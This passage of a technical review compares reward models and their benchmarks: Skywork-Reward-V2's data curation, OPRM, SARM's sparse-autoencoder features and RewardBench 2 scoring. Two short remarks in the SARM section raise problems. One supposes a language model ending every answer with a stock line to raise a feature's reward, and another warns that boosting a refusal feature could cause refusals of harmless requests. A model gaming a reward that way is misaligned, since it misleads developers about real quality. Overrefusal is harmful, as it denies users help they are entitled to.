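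Together, the two changes lift Nvidia's model from 88.8 to 91.0 and Claude from 84.2 to 86.4. TinyRM's gain is harder to determine without its separate Chat and Chat Hard scores. If it scored the same on both, its four-category average would be 84.5. If it scored at chance on Chat Hard, it would need about 84% on Chat to reach its merged score, and its four-category average would be about 79. On the four-category average, then, TinyRM's apparent tie with Claude becomes something between a slight lead and a deficit of more than five points.

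### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

In RewardBench's official test, a reward model scores each response separately. TinyRM reads both at once, which lets it look for differences between them. Pan acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison but argues that developers could set up practical systems the same way. The comparison with Claude is fairer in this respect, because judges like it normally read both responses too.

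TinyRM outputs a preference between two responses rather than a score for each, so developers cannot store scores or filter data by a score threshold. Choosing the best of many responses takes a series of comparisons, and the method does not guarantee that they are consistent. For example, A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

### How Skywork curated 26 million pairs

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary reward head and Bradley–Terry loss and focused on the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text that language models wrote, and models also produced many of the labels. The team wanted to keep the pairs whose labels people would agree with, without having people read them all.

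In the first stage, human annotators labelled a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and they had a language model run code to see whether it worked, but the final decision was theirs. The team then repeated a cycle eight times:

1. Train a reward model and test it on the human-labelled pairs.
2. For each of those pairs, retrieve similar pairs from the unlabelled pool, and retrieve more of them where the reward model did badly.
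3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

If the reward model scores the wrong response higher, the team retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise, the team retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right response. For example, the team retrieves four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. This stage produced somewhat under a million pairs.

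The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. The team checked the existing labels with two reward models, the best one from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. Where the best model disagreed with a label, language models re-evaluated the pair. The team kept a pair if its label agreed with the model trained on human-verified pairs and with either the best model or the language models. This left 26 million pairs. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of the models' reversals, which suggests that many of the public labels were wrong.

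Because its 2024 data had overlapped with RewardBench, the team guarded against contamination this time by removing pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A later search for runs as short as five words, in both prompts and responses, found no further real overlap.

### A 1.7-billion-parameter model against 70 billion

The table shows most of the resulting series alongside some older models. The last column averages scores on seven benchmarks: the three listed, RMB, JudgeBench, and two parts of PPE.

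| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 79.3 |
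| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Skywork 2024, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| Skywork 2024, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 73.8 |

INF-ORM was the best open reward model before the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model averages 1.4 points higher across seven benchmarks, although INF-ORM is about 40 times larger. The smaller model scores higher on five of the benchmarks but loses by 4.8 points on RewardBench and 8.2 on RewardBench 2, so the result depends on which benchmarks are included in the average. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version beats INF-ORM on all seven.

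On RewardBench 2, the smallest model in the Qwen3 series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores well below INF-ORM on factuality (58.2% against 74.1%) but slightly above it on maths (71.6% against 69.9%). The 8-billion-parameter model in the series reaches 79.8% on factuality. Checking whether a statement is true takes knowledge, and small networks presumably store less of it.

Liu and colleagues also compared some of the models with human judgments on a private test set. Agreement was 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 75.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 81.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

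### Data quality or size

Two of the models in the table come from the same company and share a Llama 3.1 8B backbone. The 2024 version, trained on 80,000 pairs, averages 69.1, and the 2025 version averages 85.8, a gain of 16.7 points with no change in size. Increasing model size with the new data produces smaller gains of 8.4 points from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in the Qwen3 series and 13.5 points from 1 to 8 billion in the Llama series.

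The gain depended on curating the pairs as well as adding more of them. In a test with an early version of the data, the team tracked the average score over the eight rounds of the first stage. Adding pairs with their original labels raised the score only from 70.0 to 72.2. Filtering the pairs raised it to 79.0, and also reversing labels that seemed wrong raised it to 83.0. When a reward model and language models did the filtering without people, the score reached only 74.2. With the curated versions, the score kept rising as the team added data.

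A model trained on all the public datasets combined averaged 68.9, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4.

The benefit of human annotation depended on the guidance and tools annotators had. Their filtering improved a starting model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had a description of what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 points when they had the full rules and tools.

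The choice of backbone can matter as much as its size. With the new data, the Llama 8B model scores 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 8B model. A Gemma 3 backbone with 1 billion parameters averages 76.3, while a Qwen2.5 backbone with 7 billion averages 75.4.

Better data therefore seems to account for most of the small models' success against older, larger ones. Size still matters, since every larger model in both the Qwen3 and Llama series has a higher average score than the next smaller one. Liu and colleagues expected larger backbones to do better still, but they didn't train a 70-billion-parameter model on the curated pairs because of the cost. Their results don't show how much a model of that size would gain from the same data.

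The small models also depend a good deal on larger ones, which labelled their training data. Used together as a judge, these larger models average 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Much of the compute-intensive judging took place before training, and the small model learned to reproduce it with less compute.

### OPRM: when 32 billion parameters beat 72 billion

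A larger model from the same series can even score lower. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces OPRM, an ordinal probabilistic reward model built on Qwen2.5 backbones of four sizes. The method prompts the model for a rating from 1 to 9 and reads the probability of each digit instead of having the model write one. The reward is the average of the nine digits, weighted by their probabilities.

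Training maximises the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response has a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8, and the rejected one has a 40% chance of a 5 and 60% of a 7 (made-up figures). Their rewards are 7.1 and 6.2. The chosen response wins with probability

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58.

The two tie 30% of the time, and the loss counts a tie as a failure, so training pushes the distributions apart. An optional second method, region flooding tuning, uses labels to match ratings of 1–3 with bad responses, 4–6 with normal ones and 7–9 with good ones. A reader can then interpret a reward of 8 without comparing it to others, and a wide spread of probabilities indicates uncertainty. Neither explains the rating, so OPRM is only slightly more transparent than an ordinary reward head.

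OPRM's average score over four benchmarks is 70.4 with 7 billion parameters, 72.6 with 14 billion, 74.2 with 32 billion and 73.1 with 72 billion. The OPRM paper attributes the 32-billion-parameter model's lead over the 72-billion-parameter one to the unusual strength of its backbone, which also judges responses well without any extra training.

The detailed scores suggest that much of the reversal comes from the 72-billion-parameter model's weakness on code, more than from a general failure of size. On PPE Correctness, the benchmark of checkable answers, the larger model is better on all three knowledge and maths tests. It scores 12.1 points lower on code (54.1 to 66.2) and 2.7 points lower on following precise instructions. Without the code test, it would lead on that benchmark by 0.7 points. With region flooding tuning, a change in training, the code gap shrinks to 5.2 points and the overall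 scores are 73.9 and 73.8.

OPRM trained on about 130,000 pairs, and Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on about 200 times as many. Skywork's 600-million-parameter model has higher published scores than the 72-billion-parameter OPRM on three of the four benchmarks, all except RewardBench. The comparison is rough because the two teams report scores that differ by several points for some of the same other models, but it again suggests that data can outweigh a very large size difference.

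### Newer series with the labels held fixed

Several newer projects trained reward models of different sizes on the same labels, which separates the effect of size from that of data better than a leaderboard does. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter judge to label pairs of stories. They trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels, then used these judges to train story-writing models. Among judges that output only a verdict, training with larger ones produced better writers, even when the judge was bigger than the 4-billion-parameter writer. The 32-billion-parameter judge also rated the final stories, so human readers might not agree about which writers were better.

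Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. At every size, these judges were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that gave only a verdict. But models trained with the verdict-only judges usually wrote better, reaching a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

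Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They then measured how much the 70-billion-parameter model's score improved when a language model's responses were selected or adjusted using the small models. At every size, the gain grew roughly with

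√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the language model may move from its starting behaviour. If K isn't the limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 11%. Collecting more pairs of the same kind therefore brings quickly diminishing returns, even when the labels are consistent.

For code, *CodeScaler* (2026) reports RM-Bench scores of 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its 4-billion-parameter model outscores an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which gets 81.5. But the Skywork model does better at picking the best of eight programs, scoring 41.2 to the smaller model's 39.8.

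Extra parameters also seem to have a modest effect on how well a reward model fits new data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits the error on unseen data, for a family of reward models called POLAR, with the curve

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N lowers the error by about 3%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by about 9%, provided there is enough data. A small drop in this error can still correspond to a useful gain in accuracy, but the curve makes clear why better labels are often a cheaper way to improve.

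### What it costs to score 64 candidates

A model with a reward head needs roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations per score, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. *Tiny Reward Models* adds a term to this formula, which raises the estimate by around 8% for its 400-million-parameter model.

If a prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 800, a reward model processes 1,000 tokens per score. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one score takes 2 × 8 billion × 1,000, or 16 trillion operations, and scoring 64 candidates takes about 1,000 trillion. The table is also based on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a convenient round figure.

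| Parameters | Operations for 64 candidates | Processor time for 64 candidates | One million scores, once | Processors for one million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 51 trillion | 0.13 seconds | 0.6 hours | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 1,024 trillion | 2.6 seconds | 11 hours | 30 |
| 340 billion | 43,520 trillion | 109 seconds | 472 hours | 1,259 |

The fourth column represents training. If a developer needs a million scores to train a language model, even the largest reward model can produce them in 472 hours on one processor, or about five hours on a hundred. The developer does this scoring once per training run, and every later user benefits. The last column represents best-of-64 sampling in a public service, which requires new scoring for every request. Pan's case for tiny models is based on this second kind of use, which also includes filtering large datasets and deciding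 which model should handle a task.

The first row slightly favors TinyRM, because TinyRM can't score responses one at a time. To choose among 64 responses, it could run a knockout tournament of 63 comparisons. Each comparison reads the prompt and two responses, or 1,800 tokens, so the tournament would take about 91 trillion operations, still far fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model needs. Comparing every response with every other would take 2,016 comparisons and about 2,900 trillion operations, nearly three times as many as the larger model needs.

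Operation counts also leave out differences in software. The OPRM paper reports timings for two reward models with the same 32-billion-parameter backbone on the same four processors. The model with an ordinary reward head took 5.5 minutes on the test. OPRM took 2.1 minutes because it could run on standard, highly optimised software for language models. Memory is a separate constraint. At two bytes per parameter, the three models in the table need about 0.8, 16 and 680 gigabytes, so the largest has to be spread over several processors.

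The saving in computation also depends on how much the rest of the system uses. If a 70-billion-parameter language model writes the 64 responses, the writing takes about 7,200 trillion operations. Scoring them with a 340-billion-parameter reward model would add six times that amount, so replacing a reward model that large greatly reduces the total. An 8-billion-parameter reward model adds only 14%, and replacing it with a 0.4-billion-parameter one would cut the total by about 12%.

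## SARM: rewards computed from sparse features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* introduces SARM, a reward model that adds up the contributions of individual readable features, and tests whether this makes it less accurate. SARM was trained on the cleaned version of Skywork's 2024 preference data, which has about 80,000 pairs. On RewardBench 2, the largest version, SARM-4B, scores 73.6. Skywork's black-box model with 8 billion parameters, which has the same backbone and preference dataset, scores 71.8. A black-box model with 70 billion parameters scores 72.2, and GPT-4.1 scores 72.3.

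The team concluded that interpretability had not lowered accuracy. The comparison with Skywork's model is much better matched than any available for ArmoRM, but it still lacks an important control. SARM's lead over the two larger models depends heavily on one of the benchmark's six categories.

### Half a language model and a sparse autoencoder

Zhang, Shi and colleagues' demonstration page, *SARM*, lists Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as SARM-4B's backbone. It has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 activations per token. The team first trained a sparse autoencoder on this backbone and then built the reward model around it.

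SARM's autoencoder was trained on activations from the language model's middle layer, collected by running the model on 50 million sequences of web text, about a billion tokens in total. The encoder turns the 4,096 activations into 65,536 feature strengths, 16 times as many, then keeps the 192 largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder estimates the original activations from those 192 numbers, and training minimises the squared error. Because the number of active features is fixed in advance, training doesn't need a separate penalty on feature activity.

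Sparse autoencoders are usually trained on the activations at every token. The SARM team trained theirs only on the activations at the last token of each sentence, which is normally a punctuation mark. Features learned from every token often pick up individual words, and the team wanted features that describe the content of a whole passage because a reward model scores whole responses.

They then threw away the decoder and the upper half of the language model. SARM scores a response in four steps:

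1. The first 16 layers read the prompt and the response.
2. SARM takes the activations at the last token, x.
3. The encoder turns them into features, z = TopK(W(x − b)), where W is the encoder's table of weights, b is a learned offset and TopK keeps the 192 largest values.
4. The reward head adds up the features, each multiplied by its own learned weight:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆₅₅₃₆z₆₅₅₃₆.

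At most 192 terms in this sum are nonzero. The weights are the same for every prompt, so a reader doesn't have to account for a gate like ArmoRM's.

The team trained the reward weights and the 16 remaining layers with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, in three passes over the preference pairs. They needed no ratings of individual qualities, whereas ArmoRM used about 585,000 rated examples. Training also took a modest amount of computing, with 40 hours on an RTX 3090 graphics card for the autoencoder and 40 hours on a more powerful A100 for the reward model.

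The remaining layers have about 4 billion parameters and the encoder has 0.3 billion. Because the encoder runs only once per response, scoring a response takes roughly half as much computation as with the full backbone. An ordinary reward head on the middle layer would save just as much, so the saving does not come from transparency.

SARM's features are harder to trust because the team froze the encoder during reward training but let the layers below it change. The autoencoder had learned to describe the original language model's activations, which reward training then altered. A feature that had one clear meaning on web text may have acquired others, and the team did not report how well the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations after reward training.

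### What the features respond to

The team named the features by running the finished SARM on RM-Bench and collecting the texts that activated each one. GPT-4o then described what the texts had in common and rated how consistent the pattern was from 1 to 5. The names therefore describe the features after reward training, which partly reduces the concern about changing activations. Some features were active too rarely to be named.

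Feature 58353, "calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.000801. It is active, for example, at the end of a chemistry calculation and after a remark about making code reusable. Feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.000877 and is active in, for example, a text with advice to delete the evidence of a hack.

Suppose a response contains a tidy script for stealing passwords and activates the programming feature at a strength of 40 and the harm feature at 60 (made-up figures). Their contributions are

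- programming: 40 × 0.000801 = +0.032
- harm: 60 × 0.000877, subtracted = −0.053.

Together they lower the reward by 0.021. A reader could see that the script's technical content raised the score somewhat and its harmfulness lowered it by more. But up to 190 other features also contribute to the score, which is a small share of the 65,536 but still a lot for a person to check.

Some of the feature names also look doubtful when compared with their example texts. Feature 60427, "ethical considerations", has a weight of +0.000706, and one of its example texts is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If a language model learned to end every answer with this line, the rise in reward could look like an improvement in ethics. The feature named "derogatory and offensive" is active on a mild joke about three men in a bar and on advice to live frugally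 and use aliases. In the published version of *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, a profanity feature is active both on a description of a foul-mouthed robot and on a sentence about deciding to stop swearing, so it seems to detect the topic of swearing more than swearing itself.

SARM's developers acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings, because nothing in the autoencoder's training ties them to concepts that people care about. ArmoRM avoids this by starting with named concepts and training the model to score responses on them.

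### Turning up a safety feature

Since each feature has its own weight, a developer can change what SARM rewards by editing a single number. The SARM team tried this with safety, using a method from *SAFER* (2025) to find a suitable feature. *SAFER* used a sparse autoencoder to examine an existing reward model, without making the model's score depend on the features. Its method compares how active each feature is on chosen and rejected responses to safety prompts. The SARM team took the feature most strongly associated with the safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant.

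They then scored the RewardBench 2 responses again. Rewards for the correct responses to safety prompts shifted clearly upwards, while the distribution of all other rewards hardly changed. The team took this as evidence that the feature is interpretable and gives precise control over the model's preferences.

Part of this result follows from the formula. If the constant is c, the edit changes a response's reward by

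(c − 1) × wᵢ × zᵢ,

which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. Multiplying a positive weight by more than 1 has to raise the reward wherever the feature is active. The informative part is that the feature was active on many of the safe responses and, apparently, on few others.

The feature may still be narrower than "safety". In RewardBench 2's Safety category, the correct response is always the one that doesn't comply with the request, so a feature that only detects refusals would pass this test. Strengthening such a feature could lead a language model to refuse harmless requests too. The other responses also far outnumber the safe ones, so a few hundred unwanted changes would barely alter their distribution.

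The team did not report SARM's accuracy after the edit. Before the edit, SARM scored 91.3 on Safety, compared with 94.2 for Skywork's black-box model, so an improvement would have been useful evidence that readable features help developers fix a reward model.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories:

| Category | Prompts | Correct response | Wrong responses |
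|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, such as a "bat-smacking bonus" in Test cricket |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an exact demand, such as an emoji after every sentence | Miss it |
| Maths | 183 | Right answer | Wrong answers, such as calling an 80° angle obtuse |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request, at least in part | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
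| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Clearly wrong answers |

Each item in the first five categories has one correct response and three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because it leaves more room for improvement than pairs do. Leading models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench.

The questions are also newer. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had typed into a chatbot, and the team checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests. Language models wrote both the correct and incorrect maths solutions, so a reward model can't pick out the correct one by its human style, as it could in the first version. For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't find the correct one by picking the better writer.

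Ties, a new kind of category, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A good reward model should give the right answers similar scores, all higher than that of any wrong answer. The category score combines two tests. The first is whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. If "red" scores 2.0, "violet" 1.5 and "brown" 1.2, the model passes the first test but fails the second, because violet is 0.3 above brown and 0.5 below red.

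Ai2, which runs the leaderboard, averages the six categories with equal weight, so a single Ties prompt has almost five times the influence of a Focus prompt. Some researchers leave Ties out because it doesn't suit judges that pick one best response. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, excludes it and also sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other categories, so its scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

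### The ranking depends on Focus

The table shows the category scores from the SARM paper. The last two columns give recalculated totals, the first without Focus and the second with each category weighted by its number of prompts.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Published score | Without Focus | Weighted by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
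| SARM-4B | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 69.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 76.1 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 80.8 | 36.9 | 67.8 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 76.6 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 8B | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 78.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 65.7 | 41.9 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 70.6 |

SARM-4B's published average score is 1.4 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's, but its 18-point advantage on Focus adds 3.0 points to that lead. Without Focus, SARM-4B scores lower on average than both the 70-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1. On Factuality, it trails them by 12 and 14 points, respectively.

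There is no particular reason to drop Focus, and leaving out a model's best category will always make it look worse. Weighting categories by their number of prompts has the opposite effect and puts SARM-4B 2.7 points ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model, because Focus is the largest category. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert recommends judging reward models on the "dimensions that matter most" to the user instead of a single score. A developer who wants a factually accurate chatbot would have good reason to choose either larger model over SARM-4B. One who mainly wants it to answer the question asked might prefer SARM-4B or Skywork's model, which does almost as well on Focus.

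SARM-4B's strengths and weaknesses probably come from its training data. Malik and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on the same backbone, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with two datasets. The model trained on Skywork's pairs scored 92.3 on Focus and 62.5 on Factuality, while the one trained on 270,000 pairs from the Tulu project, labelled by GPT-4o, scored 76.2 and 75.4. Like the first model, SARM-4B and Skywork's own model are strong on Focus and weaker on Factuality. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on both datasets, so it differs from SARM-4B in training data as well as in size and design.

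Data may also explain much of SARM's 7.1-point lead over ArmoRM, the other small reward model here with readable parts. Focus accounts for 3.2 of those points. The wrong answers in Focus follow the same idea as the adversarial LLMBar pairs that ArmoRM struggled with on the first RewardBench, and ArmoRM didn't have Skywork's data to help with them.

The comparison also depends on which models are included. The 70-billion-parameter model in the SARM paper is the weaker of two that Malik and colleagues trained on both datasets. The other, based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, scores 76.1, and INF-ORM scores 76.5. The SARM team's table includes neither, although the team says SARM-4B has the best overall score of all the models compared.

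The experiments by Malik and colleagues give a cleaner estimate of the effect of model size. With both datasets, replacing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the 70-billion-parameter version raises the score from 72.8 to 76.1. Factuality rises by 7 points, twice the average gain, which is consistent with the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, where the smallest models did worst on facts.

### How solid the lead over Skywork's model is

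SARM-4B scores 1.8 points higher than Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which is the best evidence that sparse features don't reduce accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) confirms that Skywork built its model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it on the cleaned dataset, from which Skywork had removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench.

A lead of this size could easily be due to chance. Some categories have so few prompts that the standard error of the difference between the two models' averages is around 1.7 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to fail on the same questions. Most of the lead comes from Ties, the smallest category. Without that category, SARM-4B would score 72.4 and Skywork's model 71.7.

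The scores of ordinary reward models with this backbone also vary by about as much. The version that Malik and colleagues trained on Skywork's pairs scores 70.5, even though they picked the best of several runs. Skywork's earlier model, trained before the company removed the overlapping pairs, scores 73.1, half a point below SARM-4B. None of these models has readable parts, so differences in training settings, random variation and a change to about 6% of the data are apparently enough to produce a 2.6-point spread, which is larger than SARM-4B's lead.

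SARM-4B appears to perform about as well as ordinary reward models with the same backbone and data. Its small lead isn't good evidence that sparse features improve accuracy, but they seem unlikely to reduce it much at this size.

### What happens when parts are changed

The SARM team also tested which parts of the design matter. When they replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. The score was 71.5 when they trained the autoencoder on every token instead of the ends of sentences.

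The first result suggests that the features learned from web text are useful, because a random layer has just as many parameters, but it doesn't show that they are better than no feature layer. An ordinary reward head works directly with the backbone's activations, and passing them through a random layer could well make them less useful. The random version scores 3.4 points below Skywork's ordinary model, so it may simply be a poor design.

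The version trained on every token scores 0.3 points below Skywork's model. Its features are as sparse as SARM-4B's, so any advantage over a black box seems to depend on training the autoencoder at the ends of sentences. That training raises the score by 2.1 points, but most of the gain comes from two categories, Ties and Focus, and the Safety score falls by 1.6 points.

The team did the rest of its tests on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a smaller backbone with 28 layers. The results show how much of the network SARM needs:

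| Layer where the team cut the 3B backbone | Parameters, with encoder | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.25 billion | 36.2 |
| 10 | 1.55 billion | 53.6 |
| 14 (SARM-2B) | 1.95 billion | 62.5 |
| 21 (SARM-3B) | 2.65 billion | 64.2 |
| 28, the last layer | 3.35 billion | 62.9 |

Cutting the network off in its first third ruins the model, but layers past the middle add little. The team reasons that a language model's later layers mostly predict the next token, which a reward model doesn't need to do. The last row may be unreliable, because its category scores are almost identical to those from a different test in which the team doubled the number of features. One of the two rows could be a copying error.

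Reducing the active features per response from the usual 144 to 48 lowers the 3B version's score only slightly, from 62.5 to 62.0. A reader would then have a third as many contributions to check. The team did not report whether the 48 features were easier to name, or whether SARM-4B would do as well with so few.

The scores of 62.5 and 64.2 are much lower than SARM-4B's 73.6. SARM-3B keeps 2.7 billion parameters, so its remaining size is unlikely to explain the whole 9.4-point gap. The 8B backbone may be a better starting point, or sparse features may reduce accuracy more in a smaller network. The team didn't report results for an ordinary reward model trained from the 3B backbone on the same pairs, which would help to separate these explanations. If that model scored 68, for example, SARM-3B's transparency and missing layers would together have lowered its score by about 4 points.

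### The control that is missing

SARM-4B differs from Skywork's model both in having a feature layer and in using only half the backbone. The direct test of the feature layer would be to cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the same layer, add an ordinary reward head, and train it on the same pairs with the same settings. A score of 75 would mean that the sparse features lowered SARM-4B's score by 1.4 points and that gains elsewhere hid the loss, while a score of 70 would mean that the features helped.

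A second useful control would be to train the full 32-layer backbone with an ordinary head and the SARM team's training settings, including three passes through the data. Malik and colleagues found that training for a second pass sometimes improves a reward model, so part of SARM's lead could come from the training schedule. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. An independent team that held the backbone and data fixed got a weaker result for SARM.

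### Where the RewardBench 2 leaderboard stands

The released SARM-4B scores 73.8 on the official leaderboard, slightly higher than in the paper. According to the model's page, *SARM*, it ranked 18th on 11 December 2025, above GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.1, first in the ranking Malik and colleagues published. It has the same backbone family as SARM-4B but was trained on 26 million pairs instead of 80,000.

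The 3- and 4-billion-parameter models from the same series, also black boxes, score 0.9 and 1.7 points higher than SARM-4B. They were trained on a much larger dataset, so the comparison is a poor test of how transparency affects accuracy. Still, a developer choosing between finished models could get slightly higher accuracy at a similar size by giving up the readable features.

In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed 84.1 as the highest RewardBench 2 score among existing models trained to output a score. Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter judge that uses written criteria, scored 82.3. No one has published a version of SARM trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs, so it is unknown whether SARM's features would stay competitive with better data.

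## SparseRM, WIMHF and hand-built features: simple predictors of preference

SARM keeps half of a language model and retrains it so that sparse features can predict preferences. Training a small predictor on a limited set of readable features takes less compute. If a few hundred features, or even four, capture most of what determines a preference, the predictor should be nearly as accurate as a black-box model and much easier to check.

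SparseRM takes its features from inside a frozen language model, and WIMHF takes them from text embeddings. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds four hand-chosen measurements to existing models.

### How SparseRM picks 256 directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, used backbones with 2, 8 and 9 billion parameters, for which other teams had already published sparse autoencoders. Most of their analysis uses Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers and 3,584 activations per token. They build the reward model in three steps:

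1. Run the frozen backbone on the chosen and rejected responses, take the last token's activations at layer 31, and let the autoencoder turn them into features.
2. For each feature, compare how often it is active on chosen and on rejected responses. Keep the 128 features that lean most towards chosen responses and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones.
3. Look up each kept feature's direction d, the list of 3,584 numbers that the autoencoder's decoder uses to represent it, and compute the projection p = d · x, where x is the last token's activations.

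A feature that is active on 30% of chosen responses and 12% of rejected ones gets a separation score of 0.18 (made-up figures).

A reward head with one hidden layer of 512 units then turns the 256 projections into a score. With c and r again standing for the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, training minimises

loss = max(0, γ − (c − r)).

A pair stops affecting training once its gap reaches γ. With this loss, SparseRM was 0.4 to 2.2 points more accurate than with the Bradley–Terry loss.

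SparseRM is harder to interpret than SARM's weighted sum of active features. Its projections are almost never zero, because they measure how far the activations point in a direction even when the corresponding feature would be inactive in the autoencoder. The hidden layer then combines all 256 projections nonlinearly, so the same direction can raise one response's score and lower another's.

The names are also less reliable. Among the top ten features for truthfulness, the team found four related to judging whether a statement is correct, including "negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". These names describe when the sparse feature is active, but the feature's projection may also carry other information.

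### Few trained weights on a full-size backbone

The reward head has roughly 130,000 weights. According to Liu and colleagues, this is less than 1% of the number trained in the rival reward models, even though training those models only adds a small correction to their backbones.

SparseRM reduces the training required, but scoring a response still requires the 9-billion-parameter backbone, at least up to the layer SparseRM reads, about three-quarters of the way through. The sparse features don't explain the small number of trained weights, since an ordinary linear head on the same frozen activations would need only 3,584.

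### Accuracy with 1,000 training pairs

The team trained a separate SparseRM for each of three tasks, using about 1,000 labelled pairs for each. The truthfulness pairs come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The safety pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the red-teaming pairs involve attempts to provoke harmful answers.

SparseRM was the most accurate of five reward models on truthfulness and beat most of the others on safety and red-teaming. GRAM, a generative reward model, did about as well. All five were trained on the same small datasets, which probably favoured SparseRM, since fine-tuning a whole backbone usually takes more data.

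The more useful comparison keeps the backbone and the training pairs fixed and changes only what the head receives:

| Input to the reward head | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the sparse features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| All activations (DenseRM) | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

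DenseRM, the black-box version, is at most 0.3 points more accurate, so transparency reduces accuracy very little here. This is a properly matched comparison, which ArmoRM and SARM lack.

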